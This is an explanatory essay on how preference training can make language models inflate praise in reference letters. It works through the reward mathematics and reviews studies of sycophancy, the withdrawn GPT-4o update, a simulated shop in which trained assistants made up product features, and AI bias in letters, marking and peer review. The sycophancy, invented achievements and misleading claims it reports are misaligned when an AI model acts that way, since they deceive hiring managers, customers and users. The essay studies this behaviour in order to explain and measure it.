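If two drafts have the same reward, raters choose each half the time. With a reward gap of 1, they choose the higher-scoring draft 73% of the time, and with a gap of 2, 88% of the time. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to every draft's reward wouldn't change these percentages.

Developers then train the model to write drafts with higher rewards, but they also hold it near its starting point so that it doesn't drift into odd text that happens to score well. In the standard version, training tries to maximise

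average reward − β × distance from the starting model

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. β sets the penalty for moving, so a small β means strong pressure towards high rewards. (Shapira and colleagues define β the other way up, so that a large β means strong pressure.)

This trade-off has an exact solution:

new probability of a draft = old probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

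Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. At the optimum, reward − β log(new probability / old probability) is the same for every draft, because otherwise the model could do better by shifting some probability to a draft with a higher value. Rearranging gives the formula. Z cancels when we compare two drafts, so training multiplies the odds of one against the other by exp(reward gap / β).

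### How 62% becomes 76%

Suppose raters prefer the inflated draft to the accurate one 62% of the time. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward gap is the logarithm of 0.62/0.38, or about 0.5. Suppose also that β is 0.25 and that the model inflated 30% of its drafts before preference training, which is odds of 0.43 to 1. Training multiplies those odds by exp(0.5/0.25), or about 7.4, to give about 3.2 to 1, so the model now inflates about 76% of its drafts.

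It inflates more often than the raters preferred inflation, because training doesn't ask the model to reproduce the raters' 62–38 split. It asks for high rewards, and an inflated draft earns a slightly higher reward every time. The result depends heavily on β:

| β | The odds of inflation are multiplied by | Inflated drafts after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 41% |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 54% |
| 0.25 | 7.4 | 76% |
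| 0.1 | 148 | 98% |

How often a model inflates praise after training also depends on how often it did so before. With β at 0.25, a model that initially inflated 1% of its drafts would reach only 7%, and one that never inflated would stay at 0%.

Developers can get a similar effect without changing the model, by having it write several drafts and keeping the one with the highest reward. If 30% of the original model's drafts are inflated and it writes four, there is a 76% chance that at least one is inflated, and the reward model would score an inflated draft highest.

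The example assumes that the raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry formula, that the reward model has learnt them perfectly, and that all inflated drafts get one reward and all accurate drafts another. It also assumes that training reaches the exact optimum and that nothing else affects the reward, such as a penalty for unsupported claims. None of these assumptions is quite true of a real model, so the 76% figure illustrates the mechanism but doesn't predict what any particular model will do.

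The assumption of equal rewards hides an effect that Shapira and colleagues point out, which is that a few comparisons that raters decide very strongly can outweigh many that they decide weakly. Suppose a tenth of the inflated drafts are absurd and beat the accurate draft only 1% of the time, while the rest beat it 60% of the time. Raters would still prefer the inflated draft in 54% of comparisons, but its average reward would be slightly lower than the accurate draft's. Very gentle training would then reduce inflation a little. With β at 0.25, though, inflation would rise from 30% to about 66%. The absurd drafts would almost disappear, and the model would mostly write the moderate exaggeration that raters liked. Losing the absurd drafts would do little to help a hiring manager, because she would have recognised those letters as inflated.

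### The reader has no vote

Either Lee or a paid rater rates each draft of Dana's letter. Lee clicks a thumbs-up after getting what he asked for, while the paid rater reads the request and imagines being Lee. The hiring manager, who would suffer the consequences if the letter were wrong, doesn't rate the drafts.

Whether training increases or reduces inflated praise depends on who rates the drafts, because the formula works the same way in either direction. If hiring managers rated them instead and preferred the accurate draft 62% of the time, the same formula would reduce the share of inflated drafts from 30% to about 5%. If half of the ratings came from hiring managers and half from people in Lee's position, the two preferences would cancel out and the share would stay at 30%.

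Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training produces more sycophancy when the person who wrote the request also rates the replies, because a user who believes something false will tend to prefer the reply that agrees. They haven't tested this. The motive is different for a reference letter, since Lee may know that Dana isn't the best analyst and still prefer the inflated draft because it will help her. But either motive would lead the requester to favor the sycophantic reply, and both would be weaker in a rater who had nothing to do with the request.

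*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on how people respond to sycophantic replies. In the first, 804 people read about a conflict between two people and judged it from one person's point of view. Some read an AI reply that took that person's side, and others read one that agreed with most human judges that the person was in the wrong. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model. In both experiments, people rated the quality of the sycophantic replies about 9% higher, so imagining the user's role was enough to produce the preference.

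The same researchers found that the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's perspective. Like the hiring manager, the other person wasn't there to object. The user got a more pleasant reply partly because the model left that person out.

The ratings are also weak because raters can't check claims about a private person. A paid rater can look up the capital of Chad, but not whether Dana mentored two junior colleagues. The detail makes the letter more vivid, and the rater has no reason to mark it down. Lee could notice that it's false, but only if he reads the draft carefully before rating it.

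In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether raters prefer corrections to persuasive agreement when they can't look up the facts. The researchers collected 266 common misconceptions and had a model write two replies to each, one that agreed persuasively and one that corrected the misconception and explained why. Crowd workers without internet access then chose between the two. These workers were not the people who held the misconceptions, so they had no stake in the answer. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to spot.

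The reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 did no better on the hard cases. It scored the persuasive falsehood above a detailed correction 45% of the time for the hardest misconceptions, and above a bare correction 95% of the time over the whole set. Given the second figure, a short, accurate draft of a letter about Dana may score lower than a long, inflated one partly because it looks like less work.

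### What raters and reward models prefer

Sharma and colleagues also analysed ordinary preference data, using 15,000 pairs of replies from a dataset that Anthropic had published. They had GPT-4 describe each pair in terms of 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or more assertive, and fitted a statistical model to predict the raters' choices from these features. Agreeing with the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the best predictors. The effects were modest. No single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful replies. But if a preference of 56% to 44% applied to inflated praise, the reward gap would be about 0.24, which with β at 0.25 would still raise the rate of inflated praise from 30% to about 53%.

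The study remains useful, though its five AI assistants are long out of date, because one of its tests comes close to commissioned praise. The researchers asked for comments on mathematical solutions, arguments and poems, and sometimes added that they had written the text or really liked it. The assistants were then more positive about the same text, and more negative if the user said they disliked it. Users can like a poem they didn't write, so the assistants were already overpraising work that might be someone else's because the user wanted to hear it praised.

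This bias in feedback grew during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, but not every other kind of sycophancy did. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring replies from the original model, those replies were less likely to give in to a user's wrong answer. They concluded that human preferences reward sycophancy among other things, and that the outcome depends on how a developer uses those preferences in training.

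In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) examined three other preference datasets. They define social sycophancy as protecting users' self-image too much, even when users have stated no belief that could be right or wrong. They compared the replies that raters preferred and rejected for 1,404 requests for personal advice. The preferred replies contained more emotional reassurance and more hedged, indirect language, but they were no more likely to accept a questionable assumption in the request or to suggest only ways of coping when the user needed to act.

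If the same is true of letters, preference training might make a model's praise warmer without making the model invent anything. Raters lose nothing by enjoying a flattering adjective. But warmth affects a letter's content as well as its tone, because a word like "outstanding" is part of the assessment the hiring manager is reading for.

More recently, Shapira and colleagues measured the bias directly in reward models. They took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief to each, and generated 64 replies that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. They scored the replies with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the replies that agreed with the mistake received a higher average reward than the corrections.

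So on most questions the reward favoured the truth. The researchers then tested whether the gap predicted behaviour by picking the highest-scoring reply from increasingly large samples. Sycophancy rose with sample size where the reward favoured agreement and fell where it favoured correction. Preference training can therefore make a model more honest on one request and less honest on another. A well-trained reward model might have learned the answer to any of these questions, but it can't have learned how good an analyst Dana is, and that knowledge is the main thing that could make it score the accurate draft higher.

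### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case outside a laboratory is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. The update made several changes, including a new training signal from users' clicks that favoured pleasing replies. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI thinks that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before its release, the model generally did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and a small trial suggested that users liked it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the evaluations used to decide on the release specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because users approved of it, and later called this the wrong decision. Users' feedback had influenced both the model's training and the decision to release it, but other people affected by what the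 model wrote for those users had no say in either.

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The problem is worse with reference letters. Lee rates the draft within a minute, but the first evidence that it was misleading may appear a year later at another company.

The episode is limited evidence about causes. OpenAI didn't publish measurements of how much each change contributed, and it reported that the model's memory of earlier conversations also made sycophancy worse in some cases. OpenAI described the withdrawn model flattering users, validating their doubts and encouraging their anger, but didn't report whether it also wrote more generous references.

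### Overstating a product to its buyer

One experiment looks at praise of something other than the user. For *Machine Bullshit* (2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues simulated a shop where an assistant helps a customer choose between products. The assistant could see some or all of a product's features, but the customer saw only the price. In each test, the customer wanted a certain feature, and the researchers controlled what the assistant knew about whether the cheapest product had it. They compared a small open model, Llama-3-8b, before and after preference training that rewarded it for customers' immediate satisfaction.

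| What the assistant knew about the feature | Said the product had it, before training | Said the product had it, after training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The "nothing" row describes a situation similar to a letter for which Lee has supplied only one fact. The untrained model mostly answered "I don't know", while the trained model made up favorable information.

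The researchers also tested whether training had made the model's information about the products less accurate. They gave it multiple-choice questions about the same features and measured the probability it assigned to each answer. These probabilities remained fairly accurate, so the training had mainly weakened the link between them and the model's claims to customers. The researchers describe this as indifference to truth, in Frankfurt's sense.

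Another language model then checked the replies for four kinds of misleading text. In the shop, paltering rose by 57.8%, unverified claims by 55.6%, empty rhetoric by 39.8% and vague "weasel words" by 26.8%. On a broader set of 2,400 scenarios with other kinds of assistants, the increases were only about 8% to 10%. These smaller figures are probably a better guide to ordinary use, because the shop was designed to create a conflict between honesty and pleasing the customer. The categories are also hard to apply consistently, since people who labelled the same replies often disagreed.

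Of the four kinds of text, empty rhetoric had no measurable effect on how good the customers' purchases were, before or after training. Paltering was harmful before training and nearly twice as harmful afterwards, when it overtook unverified claims as the most damaging kind. This suggests that in Dana's letter, "exceptional commitment to excellence" is less of a concern than a true but misleading sentence such as "She has delivered 41 projects on time".

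The result also complicates the argument that the problem comes from leaving the reader out of the ratings. In the shop, the assistant misled the same customers whose satisfaction the training rewarded. The training still rewarded deception because customers gave their ratings before finding out what they had bought. A hiring manager who rated letters as she read them might similarly reward the glowing ones, and readers in the earlier letter experiment did think better of an applicant with an inflated letter. Her ratings would protect her only if she gave them after working with Dana for a while.

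Liang and colleagues also had models serve two parties: a user who wanted honest advice and an institution with commercial interests. A reference has a similar structure, with the hiring manager in the user's place and Lee in the institution's. All four kinds of misleading text became more common. In GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, unverified claims rose by 26.1% and paltering by 9.7%. The researchers changed only the instructions, not the training, so the result shows that a conflict of interest can bring out the behaviour, whatever first caused it.

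### Flattering the user and inflating someone else

Most research on sycophancy concerns what a model tells users about themselves or their opinions. Commissioned praise is about a third person, and it reaches someone outside the conversation. A model could inflate commissioned praise without flattering the user, or the reverse. It could tell Lee bluntly that his prompt was badly written and then call Dana a genius, or flatter Lee's management style while describing Dana with care.

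Researchers define sycophancy differently even when they study only sycophancy toward users. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, found five ways of measuring it and criticized studies for not checking whether people perceive the replies as sycophantic. *Social Sycophancy* found Gemini 1.5 Flash the least sycophantic of eight models, although an earlier study of factual questions had found it the most sycophantic of the models tested.

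The differences seem to exist inside models too. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) compared three proposed kinds of sycophancy in 948 situations involving social pressure in *Gotta Catch them all*. The replies were so similar that a program given only the text identified the kind 57.8% of the time. But from the fourteenth layer of the network onwards, the three kinds were perfectly separable in the model's internal activity. If kinds of sycophancy that look alike can come from different processes, we can't assume that a model trained not to flatter Lee will be restrained about Dana.

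*Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent study of praise itself. The researchers gave models contributions of varying quality from users of varying ability, such as a child or an engineer solving an easy sum. They estimated how much praise each contribution deserved and counted only praise beyond that. Excess praise appeared in 12.0% of replies from Claude Sonnet 4.6, 15.1% from GPT-5.4, 29.0% from Qwen3 30B and 32.3% from DeepSeek V4 Flash.

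The rates behind these averages varied widely by subject. GPT-5.4 overpraised 53.9% of users' answers to moral questions, but human judges found almost no excess praise in its replies about economics and chemistry. The models were also much more likely to exaggerate how insightful someone was than what they had achieved. GPT-5.4's praise rose only about fourfold as the praise a contribution deserved rose about 200-fold on the researchers' scale.

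If models praise other people much as they praise users, they should be most generous about Dana's judgment or potential, where there is no agreed standard, and fairly accurate about the migration. But this is an extrapolation, because every compliment in the study went to the user. The study also doesn't identify a cause, because it didn't compare the finished models with earlier versions.

| Study | What the model favours or overstates | Who may be misled | Does it observe the effect of preference training? |
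|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | The user's beliefs, and texts the user wrote or likes | The user | Yes, for Claude 2 |
| Cheng and colleagues, on conflicts | The user's conduct | The user | No |
| Cheng and colleagues, on social sycophancy | The user's feelings, assumptions and conduct | The user | No, but it examines preference data |
| Shapira and colleagues | The user's false beliefs | The user | Yes |
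| Liang and colleagues | A product | The customer using the model | Yes |
| Vennemeyer and colleagues | The user's contributions | The user | No |

None of these studies compares what a model writes about a third person before and after preference training. In all of them, the person who may be misled is the one talking to the model, and could at least ask a follow-up question. The case that preference training inflates references is good, but it rests on the mathematics, the ratings and an analogy, mainly with the shop, because none of the experiments involved writing a reference letter.

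### Inflation that starts in the training text

The inflation may begin before preference training. A model has already learnt from a vast amount of text in which referees call nearly everyone outstanding. If it only continued a reference letter in the most typical way, it would inflate the praise without having been rewarded for pleasing users.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reviews conflicting research on where other forms of sycophancy come from. Some researchers found that models agreed with users before any preference training, and one team found that the training neither added to this nor removed it. Others found that models barely gave way to users before preference training.

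Yao and colleagues explain part of the disagreement by separating two behaviours. They tested 13 versions of open models, taken from different stages of training, on multiple-choice questions. In one test, the question came with a wrong suggestion, such as "I think the answer is B." Such suggestions influenced every model even before further training, and a professor's suggestion had more influence than one from an unreliable source. In the other test, the user objected after the model answered, saying "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Models with only initial training mostly kept their answers, while every version with further training gave in more often.

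Both situations can arise when Lee asks for a letter. If he begins by saying that Dana is the best analyst he has managed, the model may accept this because of its initial training. If the model writes "one of my stronger analysts" and Lee replies that this sounds lukewarm, it may give in because of its later training. Yao and colleagues found that when an objection named a different answer, most of the further-trained models dropped firmly held answers about as readily as loosely held ones. They interpret this as compliance rather than a response to evidence. The models were small, with seven or eight billion parameters, and answering multiple-choice questions is very different from writing a letter, but a model that behaved this way would abandon an accurate sentence about Dana as easily as a guess.

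The formula allows for both explanations. The old probability of an inflated draft comes from the text and developers' sample answers that the model was trained on earlier, and preference training multiplies that probability. In the worked example, earlier training leads the model to inflate 30% of drafts, and preference training raises that to 76%. Sharma and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since Claude 2 was already sycophantic before its reinforcement learning began and some forms of sycophancy then increased.

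### Obedience to "glowing"

A simpler explanation is that the model is following Lee's instructions. He asked for a glowing letter, and a rater who prefers the more glowing draft may be correctly judging that it follows the request better. On this view, the letter isn't sycophantic, and a model that ignored the word "glowing" would be a worse tool.

Obedience probably explains many of the superlatives, but it doesn't explain the inventions. Lee asked for warmth and didn't ask the model to mention junior colleagues, who may not exist. Obedience also can't explain praise that nobody requested. When Vennemeyer and colleagues added the neutral question "What do you think?" to users' contributions, GPT-5.4's rate of excess praise rose from 7.1% to 15.2%, and Qwen's from 20.4% to 37.7%. The researchers suggest that models may treat such a question as a request for reassurance. Similarly, customers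 in the shop asked whether a product had a feature without asking to be told that it did.

Obedience and inflation are hard to separate in the ratings. When a rater picks the more glowing draft, the click doesn't record whether they liked it for following the instruction, being well written or making a bigger claim. If all three usually occur together in the winning drafts, the reward model will reward all three. A model could therefore learn from thousands of reasonable choices that inventing an achievement makes a letter better.

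A fairly cheap experiment could tell these explanations apart. Researchers would need a model with published versions from before and after preference training, such as some of those in Yao and colleagues' study. They could give both versions Dana's full record, ask for "a reference" in half of the trials and "a glowing reference" in the rest, and count the claims that the record doesn't support. If the earlier version inflated its letters even when asked for "a reference", the inflation would have to come from the initial text or the sample answers. A large difference between the two requests would point to obedience, and a rise from the earlier version to the later one on the neutral request would point to preference training. Repeating the training with ratings from people who had to hire someone based on the letters would show how much it matters that the letters' readers have no say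 in the ratings.

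## How models assess and describe real people

Nobody seems to have run that experiment yet. Researchers have studied the letters, feedback and marks that models produce, and some of this work comes close to Lee's request. But the letter studies mostly lack independent facts about the person described, so they can't show whether a letter was warmer than the facts justified.

People who read recommendation letters are probably already receiving many written with AI. *Trends in Artificial Intelligence Usage in Orthopaedic Surgery Residency Applications* reports signs of AI use in 5.6% of recommendation letters in the 2022–23 application cycle and 17.6% in 2024–25. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, probably after referees had written most of the first year's letters, so the 5.6% may be mostly false alarms, but false alarms less easily explain the rise.

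### The same warmth for everyone

ChatGPT's recommendation letters are so positive that researchers have had trouble measuring differences in their tone. Kaplan, Palitsky and colleagues (2024), in *What’s in a Name?*, generated 1,400 letters with ChatGPT-3.5, giving it only a name and a purpose, such as "a research position". The researchers planned to compare the letters' emotional tone but dropped the measure because nearly every letter reached the top of the scale. Mao, Glenn and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation*, found much the same with the newer ChatGPT-5.0, whose letters for imaginary applicants in orthopaedic surgery averaged about 97 out of 99 for tone.

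Kaplan and colleagues' prompts asked ChatGPT for "a letter of recommendation", which already suggests something favourable, but they didn't ask for a glowing one. Letters written by people are nearly always positive too, so a positive tone alone doesn't show that ChatGPT inflates its praise. A better test is whether it writes less enthusiastic letters for weaker candidates.

The small West Virginia study described earlier, *Implementation of Artificial Intelligence in Writing Letters of Recommendation* (Snedegar, Pilkerton and colleagues, 2025), compared letters for seven residency applicants. The researchers took two real letters for each applicant and had ChatGPT-3.5 write a third from the qualifications in the applicant's personal statement. Eight faculty members rated each letter's quality from 1 to 5. The researchers then divided the applicants into a weaker and a stronger group, using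 scores the programme had given them before interviews.

| Who wrote the letter | Average rating, weaker applicants | Average rating, stronger applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Faculty | 2.85 | 3.63 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 4.17 | 4.13 |

The faculty's letters were better for the stronger applicants, while ChatGPT's were equally good for both groups. This isn't surprising, since ChatGPT had only the information the applicants chose to emphasise about themselves. If the same happened on Lee's team, the twelfth-ranked analyst would get as good a letter as Dana, and the hiring manager couldn't tell from the letters which of them was stronger.

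But the researchers had told the raters to judge the letter, not the candidate, and a letter about a weak applicant can be well written without exaggerating. Length may also have mattered. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), which compares feedback from teaching assistants and a language model, found that longer feedback tended to get slightly higher ratings. It suggests that length may explain much of the advantage that earlier studies found for models over human instructors. Snedegar and colleagues didn't adjust for length.

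Other readers have been less impressed by AI-written letters. The three programme directors who preferred the human originals took part in a study by Mansour, Burman and colleagues, *Should my recommendation letter be written by artificial intelligence?* In *Brain versus bot*, by Preiksaitis, Nash and colleagues (2023), 32 doctors read letters supporting promotion to associate professor and guessed whether a person or AI had written each one. They were right 59.4% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guessing. They also rated letters more highly when they thought a person had written them. The West Virginia raters might have been less generous if they had suspected that AI was involved.

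### Details that nobody supplied

In one of Kaplan and colleagues' letters, ChatGPT wrote that a man called Nicholas had qualities that "led to groundbreaking discoveries and advancements in his field". The prompt contained nothing about Nicholas except his name and the award, so ChatGPT had invented the discoveries.

An early study, *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*, gave models more information about each person. Wan, Pu and colleagues (2023) took biographies from Wikipedia, removed the names and made a male and a female version of each. They asked ChatGPT and Alpaca, an early open model, to write reference letters from these biographies, which produced 6,028 usable letters from ChatGPT and 4,228 from Alpaca. Another model then checked whether the biography supported each sentence in the letters.

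The researchers focused on what the unsupported sentences were like, not how common they were. They treated opinions as unsupported, such as the remark that someone is "a joy to work with", so a count would have mixed exaggerated evaluations with invented details.

Wan and colleagues concluded that the unsupported sentences made gender bias worse. In ChatGPT's letters, these sentences were more positive than the full letter when the subject was a man, and less "agentic" than the full letter when the subject was a woman. Agentic language presents someone as leading, influencing others or taking the initiative.

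However, their statistics suggest a different interpretation. They tested whether unsupported sentences were more positive for men and less positive for women, and ran the same tests for agency. The p-values for women's positivity and men's agency were both 1.00, which in a one-directional test means that the differences went clearly the other way. So the unsupported sentences seem to have been more positive and less agentic for both sexes. This is weak evidence that invention worsens gender bias, but it does suggest that the sentences a signatory most needs to check are also the most flattering.

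Indukuri and Agrawal (2026), in *Grounded Optimization*, had three models rewrite 25 made-up résumés to do better in automated screening. Without safeguards, the rewrites averaged between 2.48 and 5.36 detected errors per résumé, depending on the model and settings. These included terms from the wrong profession and technologies that didn't fit the dates of a job. The count also includes changes to a résumé's structure, so it doesn't measure only invented achievements.

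Prompting the model to stay within the source material eliminated all detected errors when the model was capable and its temperature was low, which makes word choice less random. With weaker models or higher temperatures, the researchers needed further automatic checks. The detectors may have missed some inventions, and a résumé has less room for anecdotes than a letter. Still, the result suggests that models can avoid much of this invention while polishing the text.

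A model can also invent details that flatter nobody. In *Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring* (2026), researchers removed names and contact details from résumés for privacy, and their automated system made up new names in 6 of 60 outputs. The larger risk the paper describes is that an invented certification in a rewritten résumé could become the basis for interview questions and then for feedback on the answers. The claim about Dana's mentoring could spread in the same way if Lee later pasted the letter into a prompt for an award nomination, because the claim would then be in the model's source material.

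### Whether women get different praise

Wan and colleagues began with 120 letters based on brief details such as name, sex, age and occupation. ChatGPT called Kelly a "well-liked member" of her academic community and Joseph a "natural leader". In the larger experiment with biographies, both models tested wrote more agentic sentences about men, even though the male and female biographies described the same career.

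The researchers reported a test statistic of 10.47 for this difference in ChatGPT's letters, which is large partly because there were thousands of letters. If half the letters were about men and half about women, the difference was about 0.27 standard deviations. The difference in positive sentences was about 0.15. These effects are small, though they could matter across many applications.

Wan and Chang (2024), in *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?*, report that the classifier behind the first study correctly labelled only 66% of sentences as agentic or communal. They trained one that was right 92% of the time, and tested GPT-3.5, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The prompts gave each model a name, sex, race, age and occupation, but no achievements. The models' letters again used more agentic language about men than about women, and the least about Black people.

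Wan and Chang also say that the models showed more gender bias than human writers. But they couldn't find a large public collection of human-written letters, so they compared the models' letters with ones that models had written from biographies in the first study. For letters, the comparison therefore suggests only that models rely more on stereotypes when they have less information about someone.

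Wan and Chang measured bias on a scale where zero means that a model uses equally agentic language for every group. When they told GPT-3.5 to show no gender or racial bias, its gender score for letters fell from 43.6 to 3.2, but its race score rose from 8.0 to 51.4.

Kaplan and colleagues found that small changes to a prompt can reverse a gender difference in the recommendation letters ChatGPT writes. They used the 100 most popular male and 100 most popular female names in the United States. ChatGPT used less agentic language for women than for men when the prompt mentioned "an early career award", but more when a longer prompt mentioned an award for an "outstanding biological scientist". In four of the six prompts, communal language or other words that guides advise referees to avoid were more common in letters for women.

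In the most recent of these studies, Mao and colleagues wrote 30 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the applicant was Hannah or Eric. Agentic words made up 2.11% of the letters for Hannah and 2.15% of those for Eric, and communal words made up 0.86% and 0.88%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Three other categories differed significantly, including words about communication, which made up 0.80% of the letters for Hannah and 0.59% of those for Eric.

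These differences could easily be due to chance, though Mao and colleagues call them systematic. They made 30 comparisons, and at the usual 5% threshold we would expect one or two to be significant even if ChatGPT treated everyone alike. When they repeated the test with every applicant called Alex, all three differences disappeared and a new one appeared, in words about helping others. But the study could reliably detect only differences of at least 0.53 standard deviations, so it might well have missed one as small as the 2023 difference.

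Models that score résumés often seem to favour women. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes an evaluation of 22 models across 70 professions in which nearly all preferred female candidates, but it also mentions contrary results. In *FAIRE* (2025), the gender differences in GPT-4o's scores were small and changed direction between professions. A model could describe Dana as less of a leader than a man with the same record and still give her a higher score, so fairness on one task doesn't guarantee fairness on the other.

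### Appraisals and feedback

There is much less evidence about staff appraisals. The closest evidence is from Wan and Chang, who also had the three models write reviews of professors. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 used the least agentic language for Black professors, especially Black women. The instruction to avoid bias reduced Llama 3's overall bias score on this task from 92.9 to 14.1, but raised Mistral's from 49.4 to 79.4. A manager who added such an instruction couldn't assume it had worked.

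These reviews described invented people, and the human comparison came from a website where students rate their teachers. A manager has more information than a student and usually has to justify a rating.

Feedback on students' work shows how models praise something they have read. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models' educational feedback in Higher Education* (2026), every model included general praise in all 35 pieces of feedback that the researchers examined. Some models were better at recognising specific progress, such as clearer learning objectives than in an earlier draft. Students may find the general praise encouraging, but they can't use it to judge the quality of their work because it appears every time.

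People do this as well. *Evaluation of bias and gender/racial concordance based on sentiment analysis* found that 98% of doctors' written evaluations of medical students were positive, whatever grade the student later received. Research reviewed in *Unveiling Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) found that women are less likely than men to get specific advice in performance reviews, and receive vague praise instead. A model that learnt this habit could give a woman a warm appraisal that was less useful than a male colleague's.

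Models can also be more critical than people. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) compared model and human comments on English essays by graduate students whose first language was not English. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 commented on every aspect of every essay, and each comment identified a problem. One of the three human assessors commented only 24% of the time but nearly always identified a problem. The other two commented much more often, and 56% and 63% of their comments identified a problem.

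The same kind of model can write letters that are always positive and comments that are always critical. This is most likely because the model follows the genre, and people expect praise in a letter of recommendation and corrections in an essay assessment. An appraisal has elements of both, so it is hard to predict how generous a model will be when writing one.

### Higher marks for weak essays, lower marks for strong ones

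In *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant mark 50 first-year bioscience essays against the rubric that the human markers had used. They tried four ways of prompting each model. Times Higher Education reported the study in August 2026 in *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans*.

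The human markers gave an average of 66.1 out of 100. In six of the eight combinations of model and prompt, the model's average was significantly higher, by up to 7.3 marks. The way someone uses a model can matter as much as which model they use. When each essay was marked in a new chat, GPT-4o's average was about the same as the humans' and GPT-5.1's was 3.6 marks lower. When GPT-5.1 marked the essays one after another in the same chat, its average was 7.3 marks higher than the humans'.

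The AI marks barely rose with the human marks, a larger problem that the averages don't show. The researchers' statistical model predicted an AI mark of about 66 for an essay that a person had marked at 50, and about 67 for one marked at 80.

We would expect a little of this compression even from a second human marker. Each essay had one human marker, and the researchers chose essays from across the range of marks. Some of the lowest marks were probably too harsh and some of the highest too generous, so a second marker would also have moved towards the middle. But they probably would not have given everyone nearly the same mark.

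Newer models do better. OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, from a research project led by the University of Cambridge, tested Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 761 psychology essays from three universities. On average, each model gave several marks too many to essays that people had marked at 50, and several too few to those marked at 75. The models' marks had 47% to 82% of the spread of the human marks, depending on the model and university. In a smaller study of 126 business assignments, Wut, Chan and Wong (2026) found only small differences between AI's marks and an educator's.

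OpRaise also found that the models gave higher marks to essays that were longer or used a wider range of words, though these features hardly affected the marks people gave. If an employer used a model to sort reference letters, a long, polished letter might have a similar advantage over a short one with better evidence.

These studies suggest that models tend not to use the whole rating scale. If this applied to appraisals, the weakest analyst on Lee's team would be rated too high and the strongest too low, even if the team's average rating were right. The studies don't directly show that models inflate commissioned praise, because nobody asked the model to favour the student, and it could read the whole essay, whereas it never sees Dana's work.

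### Scores in peer review

Peer review, in which researchers assess each other's papers before a conference accepts them, offers another comparison between human and AI judgments of the same work. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) reports the following scores for papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference.

| Reviewer | Average score | Standard deviation |
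|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.3 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5 | 6.8 | 1.0 |
| Llama | 7.9 | 0.8 |
| Qwen | 7.9 | 0.7 |

The models gave much higher scores than the human reviewers, and their scores varied less. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) sorted papers by the score that one human reviewer had given them, then compared the other human reviews with reviews written entirely by AI. The AI scores were higher at every level of quality, but rose only slightly as quality increased. *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?* (2025) matched human and AI reviews that made the same overall recommendation about the same paper. The AI reviews still gave higher scores for soundness, presentation and contribution.

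The effect is much smaller when a person uses AI to help with a review. According to *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025), an analysis of ICLR found that at least 15.8% of reviews were AI-assisted and gave scores about 0.14 points higher than human reviews of the same paper. The papers' chance of acceptance rose by 3.1%. Perhaps most reviewers chose the score themselves and used AI only for the wording. A manager who decides what to say about Dana before using the model might likewise avoid much of its bias toward praise.

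AI reviewers may also favour text written by AI. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), they scored AI-written papers 0.14 to 0.33 points higher than comparable human ones. When human judges compared the papers in the 15 pairs with the largest gaps in favour of the AI paper, they preferred the human paper 56.7% of the time and the AI paper 33.3%. These were the most extreme cases, so human judges would probably disagree less with the AI reviewers about ordinary pairs. But if employers start using models to screen references, an AI-written letter could help a candidate for reasons unrelated to her work.

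### An experiment with known facts

To find out whether models exaggerate in recommendation letters, researchers need subjects whose merits they know. They could write records for an imaginary team of twelve analysts, with Dana ranked fourth. Experienced managers would first rank the records without seeing the intended order. If the managers disagreed with that order, the researchers would rewrite the records until the facts clearly supported each analyst's rank.

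Each record would have a male and a female version. As in the experiment proposed earlier, models from before and after preference training would write both "a reference" and "a glowing reference". Writing 20 letters for each of the 96 combinations would give 1,920 letters, with 240 about men and 240 about women for each request and model version. If the letters vary independently, that is enough to detect a gender difference of 0.27 standard deviations more than 80% of the time. Managers would also write letters from the same records, to provide the human comparison that Wan and Chang lacked.

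Checkers would compare every letter with its record and count false claims, invented details and material omissions separately. Other people would read only the letter and estimate where the analyst ranked among the twelve. Their estimates could go wrong in two ways, as these invented numbers illustrate:

| True rank | Average estimate if letters exaggerate everyone equally | Average estimate if letters make everyone sound alike |
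|---|---|---|
| 4th | 2nd | 3rd |
| 8th | 6th | Between 3rd and 4th |
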